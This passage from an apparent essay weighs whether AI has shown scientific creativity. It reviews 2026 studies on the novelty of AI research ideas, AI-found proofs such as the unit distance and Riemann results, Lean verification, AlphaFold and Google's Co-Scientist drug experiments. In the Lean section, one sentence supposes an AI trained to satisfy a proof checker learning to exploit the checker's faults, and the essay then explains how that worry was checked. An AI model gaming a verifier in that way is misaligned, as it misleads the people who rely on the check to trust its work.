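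The largest experiment with working agents also found AI research less novel than human research. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. People chose the research topics, and the agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) reports that raters in blind comparisons scored the agents' studies higher than recent human preprints on rigour but lower on novelty and significance. *rTaste* (2026) asked frontier models to propose small experiments inspired by recent papers, and found that most were sound but few opened a new direction. However, it did not compare them with human proposals, and few human experiments open a new direction either.

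Gu and Krenn (2026), in *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, asked research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate ideas that an LLM had tailored to their work. More than 100 leaders rated over 4,400 ideas and called a quarter of them interesting, according to Frontier, a website that scores new papers.

### Are the ideas too much alike?

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, studied how varied AI models' hypotheses are in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They removed the hypotheses from recent preprints and asked 26 models to propose their own from the remaining background. Models that answer at once gave similar hypotheses, while models that reason first gave hypotheses that differed more from one another and from the scientists' own.

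Every model proposed null hypotheses, which predict that something has no effect, less often than people did. Bao and colleagues attribute the difference to the scientific literature, because journals publish few negative results and scientists leave most of their failures in notebooks. The difference could matter for major discoveries as well as routine ones, since the failure to detect Earth's motion through the ether was one of the clues that led to relativity.

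*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) seems to contradict the finding about reasoning. The researchers identified the earlier studies behind each of 11,683 published papers, gave those studies to nine models, and sorted the resulting ideas by type. Between 47% and 64% of the AI ideas were about connecting separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Turning on reasoning raised the share from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

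Both findings can be true, because Bao's team measured how far apart the hypotheses were in meaning, while Chen's team classified ideas by the kind of approach they took. A model could propose combining ten very different pairs of methods, and its ideas would differ widely in meaning but all take the same approach. The task may encourage such combinations, because a model given a handful of papers will naturally try to connect them. Chen's team found the same pattern with differently worded prompts, but the models still started from the handful of papers.

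Hassabis expects many of the biggest advances to come from combining fields, so a tendency to connect ideas isn't necessarily a fault, though it is difficult to choose which ones to connect. Models rarely replaced a faulty part of an existing method or separated two things that earlier work had mixed up, while people did so more often.

### Can AI tell which ideas will work?

When a model produces thousands of ideas, researchers need a way to find the good ones. AI judges are unreliable at this when they work from general criteria. In the physics study, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro scored AI-written plans almost a full point higher than human ones, a preference the physicists did not share. In Bao's study, the correlation between the AI judges' scores and the scientists' scores was 0.35 or less. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small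 changes to the set-up can reverse a verdict on novelty.

Models do better at predicting results that someone can check. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) is an early example. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a system built on GPT-4.1 predicted which of two ideas would perform better. It was right 64.4% of the time in natural language processing, well ahead of human experts, and 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas. That accuracy is useful for deciding what to try first, but using the system to reject ideas would still discard many good ones.

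Specialised training can also teach a model to judge ideas more as scientists do. Bao's team trained a model on the scientists' ratings. In biology, the model picked the hypothesis 69% of the time that a scientist had found more novel. Peer reviewers agree with each other about 61% of the time on a similar test. Such a model learns what scientists like now, which may not help it recognise an idea that will change their minds.

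*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of research taste with much stronger models. It gave 20 models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI research. Each chose which experiments to run, and the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. To reach the same score, the best expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

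Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so this result gives Hassabis little support. Adapting known methods is the sensible strategy with 40 hours on one processor and a score to maximise. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0 lost its advantage over the experts, and its ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure, but the drop fits Hassabis's view that today's methods depend on a clear objective. The benchmark does not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, which is the part of taste he cares about most.

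### Good scientists and great ones

Hassabis's claim is about what separates great scientists from good ones, but these studies mostly compare AI with good ones. The human ideas come from working researchers, ordinary published papers, or doctoral students who had a few hours for the task. Even if AI matched all of these, that would not show it could do what Einstein did.

A high novelty rating also doesn't mean an idea is important. When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, a panel of geologists would probably have rated his idea high for novelty and low for its chance of being right. Most geologists didn't accept it until the 1960s. When the scientists in Bao's study decided whether to pursue a hypothesis, they cared much more about whether it was likely to be true than about its novelty.

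*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) estimates the importance of ideas from how often similar papers are cited. AI ideas scored 0.387 on average, and human follow-up papers scored 0.492. But the method's estimates for real papers had a correlation of only 0.155 with those papers' actual citations, so it is a poor way to identify a major new theory.

Averages are a poor guide to rare successes. If one idea in 10,000 were a breakthrough, a random sample of 49 would have about a 0.5% chance of containing one. A source can also have better ideas on average but fewer exceptional ones. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and an AI's average idea is 0.3 standard deviations better than a scientist's, but the standard deviation of its ideas is 20% smaller. About one in 32,000 of the scientists' ideas would be at least four of their standard deviations above their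 average, compared with about one in 530,000 of the AI's. The AI could produce as many of these ideas by generating about 17 times as many in total, but only if it kept finding new ones and somebody could recognise the best.

Short trials can similarly miss the value of ideas that take years to develop and test. A hundred hours is enough to find out whether a new prompt improves an LLM's answers. Einstein's thought experiment about a falling observer led him almost at once to predictions, including that gravity bends light. But he needed eight years to reach his equations, and astronomers did not measure the bending until 1919, so a hundred-hour trial would have missed both the equations and the measurement.

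Models can clearly propose new hypotheses that working scientists find interesting, but these results provide little evidence about Hassabis's claim about breakthroughs. The agents' low novelty scores make his claim somewhat more plausible, but reviewers are better at recognising a solid next step than the start of a new theory.

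## AI results in mathematics

Much of this trouble with reviewers doesn't arise in mathematics, because a proof is either valid or not, a computer can often check it, and mathematicians already know which open problems they care about. AI systems settled some of the most famous open problems in 2026, after Hassabis spoke at Davos in January, so the results bear mainly on whether his claim still holds in December. A proof's validity also doesn't show how much invention went into it, which depends on what the solution consists of and what people contributed.

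### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2n. OpenAI (2026) quotes a 2005 book that calls Erdős's question "possibly the best known" problem in combinatorial geometry.

Erdős found that he could get more unit distances from a grid by choosing a longer distance within it as the unit. Two grid points are √m apart when their horizontal and vertical separations, a and b, satisfy a² + b² = m. For m = 5 there are 8 possibilities, counting signs and order. For m = 65 there are 16, because 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. The second way exists because 65 = 5 × 13, and both primes factor into complex numbers, with 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor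 of 13 gives a point √65 from the origin. With k different primes of this kind, there are 2^k ways to choose the factors, and rotating each product by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° gives 4 × 2^k points at the same distance.

Shrinking the grid by a factor of √m turns all these distances into 1. But each extra prime is larger than the last and needs a much bigger grid, so the gain is small. Erdős's construction has at least

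n^(1 + c/log log n)

unit distances, where c is a constant. The exponent sinks back towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, or in symbols that the maximum is n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) stands for something that shrinks to zero. He could prove only that the maximum is at most about n^(3/2), which follows from the fact that two circles of radius 1 cross at no more than two points. In 1984 other mathematicians lowered this to n^(4/3), and there the matter stayed.

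On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The proof shows that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) unit distances. Sawin soon gave a specific value for ε in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

The new construction replaces Erdős's complex numbers with the integers of much larger number systems, called number fields. A field's degree d is the number of coordinates needed to describe one of its elements. Erdős kept the degree at 2 and used more and more primes, while the model's proof uses small primes and lets the degree grow. Each prime then splits into more and more factors, so the number of ways to choose among them grows roughly like A^d for some constant A. The number of points needed, n, grows like B^d. Each point therefore has about n^ε neighbours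 at distance 1, where ε = log A / log B doesn't shrink as d increases. The final step projects the points onto the plane.

This could fail if the field's integers are spread too thinly, or if some choices of factors don't correspond to any number in the field. Sawin explains that the proof needs fields in which both problems stay limited as the degree rises, and that it gets these fields from a method Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964.

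The human part was small. Lijie Chen, a researcher at OpenAI, used the model, and two colleagues, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, verified the proof. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, points out that the technical paper has no human co-authors. Outside mathematicians then wrote a shorter, human-checked version of the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon et al., 2026), which contains this version, says that trying number fields was not altogether a new idea, but that making it work involved subtleties. Most experts also seem to have believed the conjecture, which gave them little reason to spend months looking for a counterexample.

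Sendhil Mullainathan, whose team ran the experiment with simulated orbits, calls the result a conceptual advance built on existing ideas. That seems fair. Erdős's grid already used the simplest field of this kind, and the Golod–Shafarevich method was more than sixty years old. The new idea was that this method could repair the grid's weakness. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the tools were not new, but their use in this area appears to have been. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told the magazine that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

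Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who contributed to the outside commentary, explained the model's advantage differently. He thinks AI systems can work for longer than people "in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed, which would make stamina part of the advantage. Stamina is hard to separate from creativity, because a person who tries an unpopular idea and keeps at it until it works usually gets credit for both.

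Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called the result a milestone in AI mathematics, and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). But several of the experts OpenAI consulted told Scientific American that a proof of the conjecture would have been much richer than a counterexample, since such proofs usually need new insights that apply elsewhere.

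### The Jacobian conjecture

Two months later, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared that anyone with a little calculus can check. The conjecture concerns maps that use only polynomials to turn one list of n complex numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant is an expression built from such a map's derivatives. Where it isn't zero, the map is locally invertible, meaning that it never sends two nearby points to the same place. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that a polynomial map that is locally invertible everywhere must also be globally invertible, meaning that it never sends any two different points to the same place.

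Other functions can break this rule. The exponential function e^x has a derivative that is never zero, yet it takes the same value at 0 and 2πi. The conjecture is, in effect, that polynomials cannot do this. In one dimension this is easy to prove, because a polynomial whose derivative is never zero has to be a straight line.

In three dimensions it is false. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, sets out the counterexample on his blog in What's new's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

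(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking the three points by hand takes a few minutes. Checking the determinant by hand takes longer, but a computer algebra program does it immediately.

Such a map is hard to find. The polynomials have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have degree 18, and a polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, all of which must be zero. Tao compares this with the 120 coefficients of a general polynomial of degree seven. The map consists of three polynomials, so 360 is a fairer count, but that is still far fewer than the 1,329 equations they must satisfy. Even if each of the 360 coefficients could only be −1, 0 or 1,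 there would be about 10^172 maps to try. Tao concludes that nobody was likely to find the example by brute force.

Mathematicians have since explained most of what seemed miraculous about the counterexample. Tao's explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. If the cubic has roots 1, 2 and 3, the linear factor could be x − 1, x − 2 or x − 3. Three different pairs of factors therefore give the same product, so the multiplication map is not globally invertible. But if the linear factor is known to be close to x − 1, its root must be 1. The map is locally invertible in this way wherever the two factors have no root in common, so it has both of the properties a counterexample needs.

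Each pair of polynomials has five coefficients in total, but the space of pairs has to be ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao first fixes one quantity, the resultant, at 1, which guarantees that the factors share no root and also removes a redundancy of scale. That leaves four dimensions, and fixing one coefficient of the cubic leaves three. The result is a surface-like object in five-dimensional space that satisfies one cubic and one quadratic equation. With the right choice of coefficient, it is equivalent to ordinary space, though there is no obvious reason why it should be. Tao proves the equivalence by calculation and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

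Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced the map on 20 July after using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that his announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the map. They verified the example the day it was announced, using Isabelle, a proof checker independent of Lean.

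Tao describes his explanation as retroactive, so it may not reflect how Claude found the map. Claude may have used the geometry of cubic polynomials, or some cleverly restricted search whose result the geometry explained only later. Finding the map through the geometry would be much better evidence of a new idea. Either way, the ingredients are classical, and mathematicians were using resultants in the nineteenth century. The counterexample leaves the two-dimensional case open, and the geometric picture will be a more impressive discovery if it helps there.

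### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for suitable values of s is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The function extends to nearly all complex numbers s. Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. These zeros determine how far the count of primes differs from a smooth estimate. The hypothesis is equivalent to the error in the count up to x never exceeding a constant times √x log x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the usual estimate is off by about 38,000.

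On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he found with Claude. The same method covers the generalized hypothesis, which makes the corresponding claim about a larger family of functions.

The proof follows a line of attack that worked on a simpler relative of the problem. In the 1940s André Weil proved a version of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary argument for many of the same equations. To limit the number of solutions, N, he constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero M times over at each. (The polynomial (x − 1)³, for instance, is zero three times over at 1.) A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so

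N × M ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/M

A larger multiplicity M gives a tighter limit. A repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative. The analogy with whole numbers fails here because there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Alpöge calls the new argument a descendant of Stepanov's. It uses theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift serves the same purpose as one extra degree of multiplicity, so a long chain of lifts can replace the repeated zeros in Stepanov's argument. The proof applies this to a sum over prime powers up to X, and Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts. If X is a million, the chain has 1,000 lifts. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as the detail that will make fellow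 mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says there were tens of similar moments.

Alpöge and Claude both shaped the approach. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the problem. By his account, he had them combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work to the right analogue of that setting, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins on 6 October with a determinant that OpenAI had announced and ends on 16 November with the generalized hypothesis. He recognised OpenAI's argument as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. So he supplied the analogy, and Claude seems to have supplied most of what made it work over the whole numbers.

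Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so readers might suspect him of giving it too much credit. He also acknowledges that he has little mastery of the theory behind the later steps and that he partly paraphrased Claude's summary when describing them. Transcripts of the sessions would be better evidence than his memory or the summary.

The one earlier attempt to compare was in August, when staff at Anthropic asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, though it proved something else about the zeta function. The contrast suggests that Alpöge's direction mattered, but the ideas that OpenAI announced in October weren't available in August, and the two attempts may have differed in many other ways.

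### How the Lean check works

Alpöge published 175,187 files of Lean instead of a paper, about 17 million lines in total and probably more Lean than people have ever written by hand, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Written out for people, the argument would fill about 60,000 pages. Alpöge first gave a figure of over 250,000 pages and later said it was a joke, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

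A Lean proof can be verified without anyone reading it. Lean breaks the proof into steps small enough for a compact program, the kernel, to confirm that each one follows from the axioms. A longer proof takes longer to check but is no less trustworthy. The result can still be wrong or misleading if the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means, if the proof relies on an extra assumption, or if the kernel has a bug. These are reasonable worries about an AI-written proof, since a system trained to satisfy a checker might learn to exploit the checker's faults.

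The organisations behind Lean dealt with all of them within a day. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where specialists had already vetted it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of these kernels have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. The kernels worked on an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not have reached them.

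Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent kernel called nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 declarations behind them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that nanoda checked the full exported proof in less than 28 minutes.

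Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Six kernels accepted it. Nearly all of the original was therefore padding, as Alpöge had guessed, which gives some hope that the proof contains a manageable number of ideas.

### Does the Riemann proof contain a new concept?

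Many mathematicians expected that any proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need new ideas. In March, Williams reports, Tao said that people prize the problem partly because they are "pretty sure" it needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The Lean and Mathlib communities already refer to the "new ideas in this proof", but they had checked the code, and that check does not assess a proof's ideas.

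The people trying to explain the argument have not yet fully worked it out. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but does not derive one arithmetic bound. Both authors can describe the argument's overall structure, but readers still have to trust the Lean code for its hardest part.

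The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that no human can reasonably claim to understand the proof and that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. The objection about certainty was weak once the proof had been checked, but the one about understanding is much harder to dismiss. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the problem, has taken a similar position. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute will not award the prize on formal verification alone, because its rules require that mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it.

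The best candidate for a new concept is the use of a chain of theta lifts in place of multiplicity. Theta lifts date from the 1960s and 1970s, and specialists routinely use a single lift, but using √X of them to imitate repeated zeros seems to be new. The concept would pass the test that groups passed if other number theorists could define it independently of this proof and use it to solve another problem. The method already extends to the generalized hypothesis, which is a small step toward that, though the two problems are closely related. Williams thinks it is too early to say whether the proof will yield ideas for other areas, and as of early December that still seems right.

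Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be mathematics' Move 37 moment. He means it as high praise, but Hassabis counts Move 37 as only extrapolation, so the comparison favours Hassabis's claim more than Yates probably intended.

### Other results from the autumn

The other proofs came so close together that there is little outside opinion on most of them. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. A wave can focus very sharply at a single instant, and the conjecture limits how often it can do so over a period of time. The result is important mainly because it implies two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case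 only in 2025.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant proposed in the late 1970s. The statement concerns two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant stays easy to compute for larger tables because subtracting rows from one another simplifies the table without changing the answer. The permanent has no such shortcut, and its definition has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms for a table of 20 rows. VP ≠ VNP means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent must grow faster than any power of the table's size. It is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, which remains open. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, called the VP ≠ VNP result the year's most important in the field so far.

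Earlier that month, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of a run. The conjecture says that if a polynomial of low degree takes yes-or-no inputs, always stays between 0 and 1, and varies a reasonable amount, then at least one input has a noticeable influence on its value. A classical computer can look for that input, read it and repeat, so a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer. Human experts have worked through this proof and understood it, which is further than they have got with the Riemann proof.

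Google DeepMind, which Hassabis now chairs, followed on 2 December with a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. A team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The conjecture concerns number systems in which factoring into primes may not be unique. If one allows √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). A class group measures how badly unique factoring fails, and in the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each possible group should occur. In the basic case, groups with more symmetries are rarer. Of the two groups with nine elements, one has 6 symmetries and the other 48, so the first should occur eight times as often. The proof is a good result, and by Hassabis's own standard it is a solution to a problem that Cohen and Lenstra posed.

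Elliptic curves provide a more modest example. These are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Quanta Magazine reported in November that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Quanta took the race for the record as a sign of AI's current limits. That view is understandable, because the searches pushed a human method further than people had but did not replace it, and a higher record does little to show whether ranks have a limit.

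### The results side by side

| Result | Who posed the question | Who chose the approach | New concept? | Experts' view of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Erdős, 1946 | Apparently the model | New use of known tools | A milestone, though a proof would have been richer |
| Jacobian | Keller, 1939; Mathew prompted the attempt | Unclear | Classical ingredients in a surprising combination | A milestone; two dimensions still open |
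| Riemann | Riemann, 1859 | Alpöge at first, then largely Claude | Undecided; perhaps the chain of theta lifts | The most famous open problem in mathematics |
| Local smoothing | Sogge, 1991 | Unclear | Unclear | High, because two central conjectures follow |
| VP ≠ VNP | Valiant, late 1970s | Unclear | Unclear | Fortnow's complexity result of the year so far |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | Aaronson and Ambainis, 2009 | Probably the research system | Unclear | A long-open problem in quantum computing |
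| Cohen–Lenstra, one case | Cohen and Lenstra, 1980s | Pagano and the agents | Unclear | Too recent to say |
| Elliptic curve ranks | Mathematicians, over decades | Elkies, for the main technique | No | A record; the main question is still open |

The strongest support for Hassabis's claim is in the column on who posed the question, where every entry names people. The column on new concepts has the most gaps, and those will take longest to fill.

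### How much should a solution count?

On a strict reading, none of these results contradicts what Hassabis said at Davos. He wanted an AI that could come up with something like the Riemann hypothesis, and he had ruled out in advance solutions to existing conjectures, such as Claude's proof. He can't fairly be accused of changing his standard afterwards, since he set it when AI had answered only some of Erdős's easier questions.

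But solving a problem can require invention, as Galois's solution did. Mathematicians regard Andrew Wiles and Grigori Perelman as great for proving Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, which other people had posed.

A machine's proof is weaker evidence of invention than a person's. Sanderson, in *If math is more than proof* (2026), describes a view now common among mathematicians, that proofs always served as a proxy for human understanding. A person could hardly prove a famous conjecture without first understanding something new. A system that can keep 17 million lines consistent might prove one by working through a great many familiar steps. Tao, in *Math 2.0* (2026), thinks too much emphasis is placed on solving open problems automatically, and would rather see AI tools support mathematical understanding.

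A theorem can have one proof that is full of new theory and another that is mostly ingenuity, so the statement alone can't settle the matter. Weil rebuilt much of the foundations of algebraic geometry to prove his theorem, and his wider conjectures led Alexander Grothendieck to some of the most influential new concepts of the twentieth century. Stepanov later reached many of the same results by constructing a polynomial. We know the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not yet which kind of proof Claude found.

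The unit distance result is the clearest case for the generous reading, though the problem is much less famous. People understand the proof well enough to say what the idea was, and the model seems to have had little human direction. It connected two areas in a way that experts had not made work, and its answer went against the prevailing belief. This comes close to borrowing a pattern from another subject, which Hassabis said a great scientist might do. The result falls far short of relativity, as does nearly everything mathematicians publish, but it makes the claim that AI has "no true creativity" harder to defend than the claim that it has produced "no breakthrough conjecture".

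### Conjectures from machines

Computer programs have proposed conjectures for decades. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that compared numerical properties of graphs (networks of points and lines) and proposed inequalities between those properties. One conjecture, which Fan Chung proved in 1988, was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them. As a simple substitute for taste, Fajtlowicz had the program keep a new inequality only if it improved on all the earlier ones for at least one known graph.

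In 2021 a team in Israel described the Ramanujan Machine, which searches for formulas that match constants such as π and e to many decimal places. It has produced formulas that nobody had proved. Both programs produced new conjectures without being language models or anything like a general intelligence, so Hassabis's September remark that AI can't come up with a new conjecture, taken literally, was long out of date when he made it. The results don't meet his demand for a breakthrough, because people chose what sort of statement the programs would look for, and no one has likened the results to the Riemann hypothesis in importance.

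Claude had more choice over what to prove when it attempted the hypothesis in August 2026. Anthropic describes the theorem it proved instead as an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude offered to write up the findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then examined how the result related to earlier work, on which it builds. The staff had named the subject but not the theorem, so Claude deserves more credit for posing this problem than for posing the one behind the famous proof in November, though the August result is much less important.

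Finding a long proof also involves making conjectures, because mathematicians have to guess which intermediate statements are true before proving them. Claude's suggestion of √X theta lifts was a guess of this sort. If a mathematician had published it in October without a proof, specialists might well have called it a bold conjecture. But it would have been a conjecture about how to answer Riemann's question, and Hassabis is asking for a question that mathematicians would still want to work on if Riemann had never lived.

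## AI results in the natural sciences

Natural scientists can't check a new explanation by computer the way mathematicians can check a proof with Lean. A biologist has to run experiments, which may take years and may test something slightly different from the original idea. An AI's creativity in such a case depends on who framed the question and who formed the hypothesis, while its success depends on what the experiment confirmed.

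### AlphaFold

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, which largely determines what the protein does, from its sequence of amino acids. Hassabis and Manyika explain that this is hard because an average protein could take about 10^300 shapes, and a program that tried them all would need longer than the age of the universe. AlphaFold considers only plausible shapes and can produce one for a new protein within seconds.

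AlphaFold's reputation rests on CASP, a blind test held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet made public, and competitors predict the structures from the sequences alone. Using unpublished structures also guards against leakage of the answers into a system's training data. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to an experiment. The score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom.

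Hassabis chose protein structure prediction partly because, like choosing a move in Go, it suited the methods he had. He also looks for what he calls "root node" problems, whose solutions open up new branches of research. Protein structure prediction was one because biologists could use the structures to study diseases and design drugs.

People framed the question AlphaFold addresses and supplied its main hypothesis. In the middle of the twentieth century, Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme, watched it refold by itself, and concluded that a protein's sequence determines its shape. AlphaFold relies on that idea. Its network must contain a great deal of information about how proteins are built, but nobody can state that information as a law, and AlphaFold predicts the finished shape without explaining how the chain folds. The network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law had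 a similar limitation. AlphaFold transformed structural biology without proposing a theory, so a result's importance to science is poor evidence of creativity in Hassabis's sense.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets. Two outside companies made and tested the designs, and found ones that worked for 14 of the targets. This is an impressive result, but a protein that attaches to its target is a useful product and doesn't explain anything new about nature.

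### How Google's Co-Scientist works

Google's Co-Scientist, introduced in February 2025, does propose explanations. A scientist gives it a research goal in ordinary language, and it returns hypotheses with plans for testing them. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe it as a team of AI agents, all running on Gemini 2.0, that split the work.

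A generation agent searches the literature, simulates debates between scientists and writes the first hypotheses. A reflection agent reviews them for mistakes and checks whether anyone has already published them. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in pairs, usually through another simulated debate, and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. An evolution agent rewrites the leading hypotheses by combining them, simplifying them or drawing analogies, while a proximity agent groups those that are nearly the same. A meta-review agent finds recurring criticisms and passes them to the other agents for the next round.

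Co-Scientist invents by searching for hypotheses and testing them, but the test is an LLM's opinion. Across 203 research goals, the best ratings rose the longer the system ran. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that a higher rating is not independent evidence that a hypothesis is true. When experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 problems, Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random rankings would have averaged 2.5.

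### The drug experiments

Gottweis and colleagues then tested some of the ideas in the laboratory. They first asked the system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists looked at the 30 highest-ranked candidates and chose five, and three of the five slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. All three already had some evidence in their favour. One of them, binimetinib, had been tested in a clinical trial in patients with relapsed leukaemia, with limited success.

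The team then asked the system for drugs that nobody had tested against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory. Experts chose three of the suggestions, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at 10 nanomolar and that of a line of non-cancerous cells at 180. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold gap. But halving growth in two of the other three leukaemia lines took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to slow them would have harmed the non-cancerous cells first. The system rated the idea only moderately novel, because researchers had already explored the protein that KIRA6 blocks as a target in this cancer.

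A 2026 revision of the paper adds seven drug combinations. Five worked better than the drugs' separate effects would predict in one line of leukaemia cells, and three did in another, but only two did in both.

Co-Scientist also suggested targets for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Experts chose three, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced the scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is an approved cancer treatment. In a March 2025 New Scientist article on the result, Steven O'Reilly, a researcher at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, objected that the drugs were already well known to work against fibrosis.

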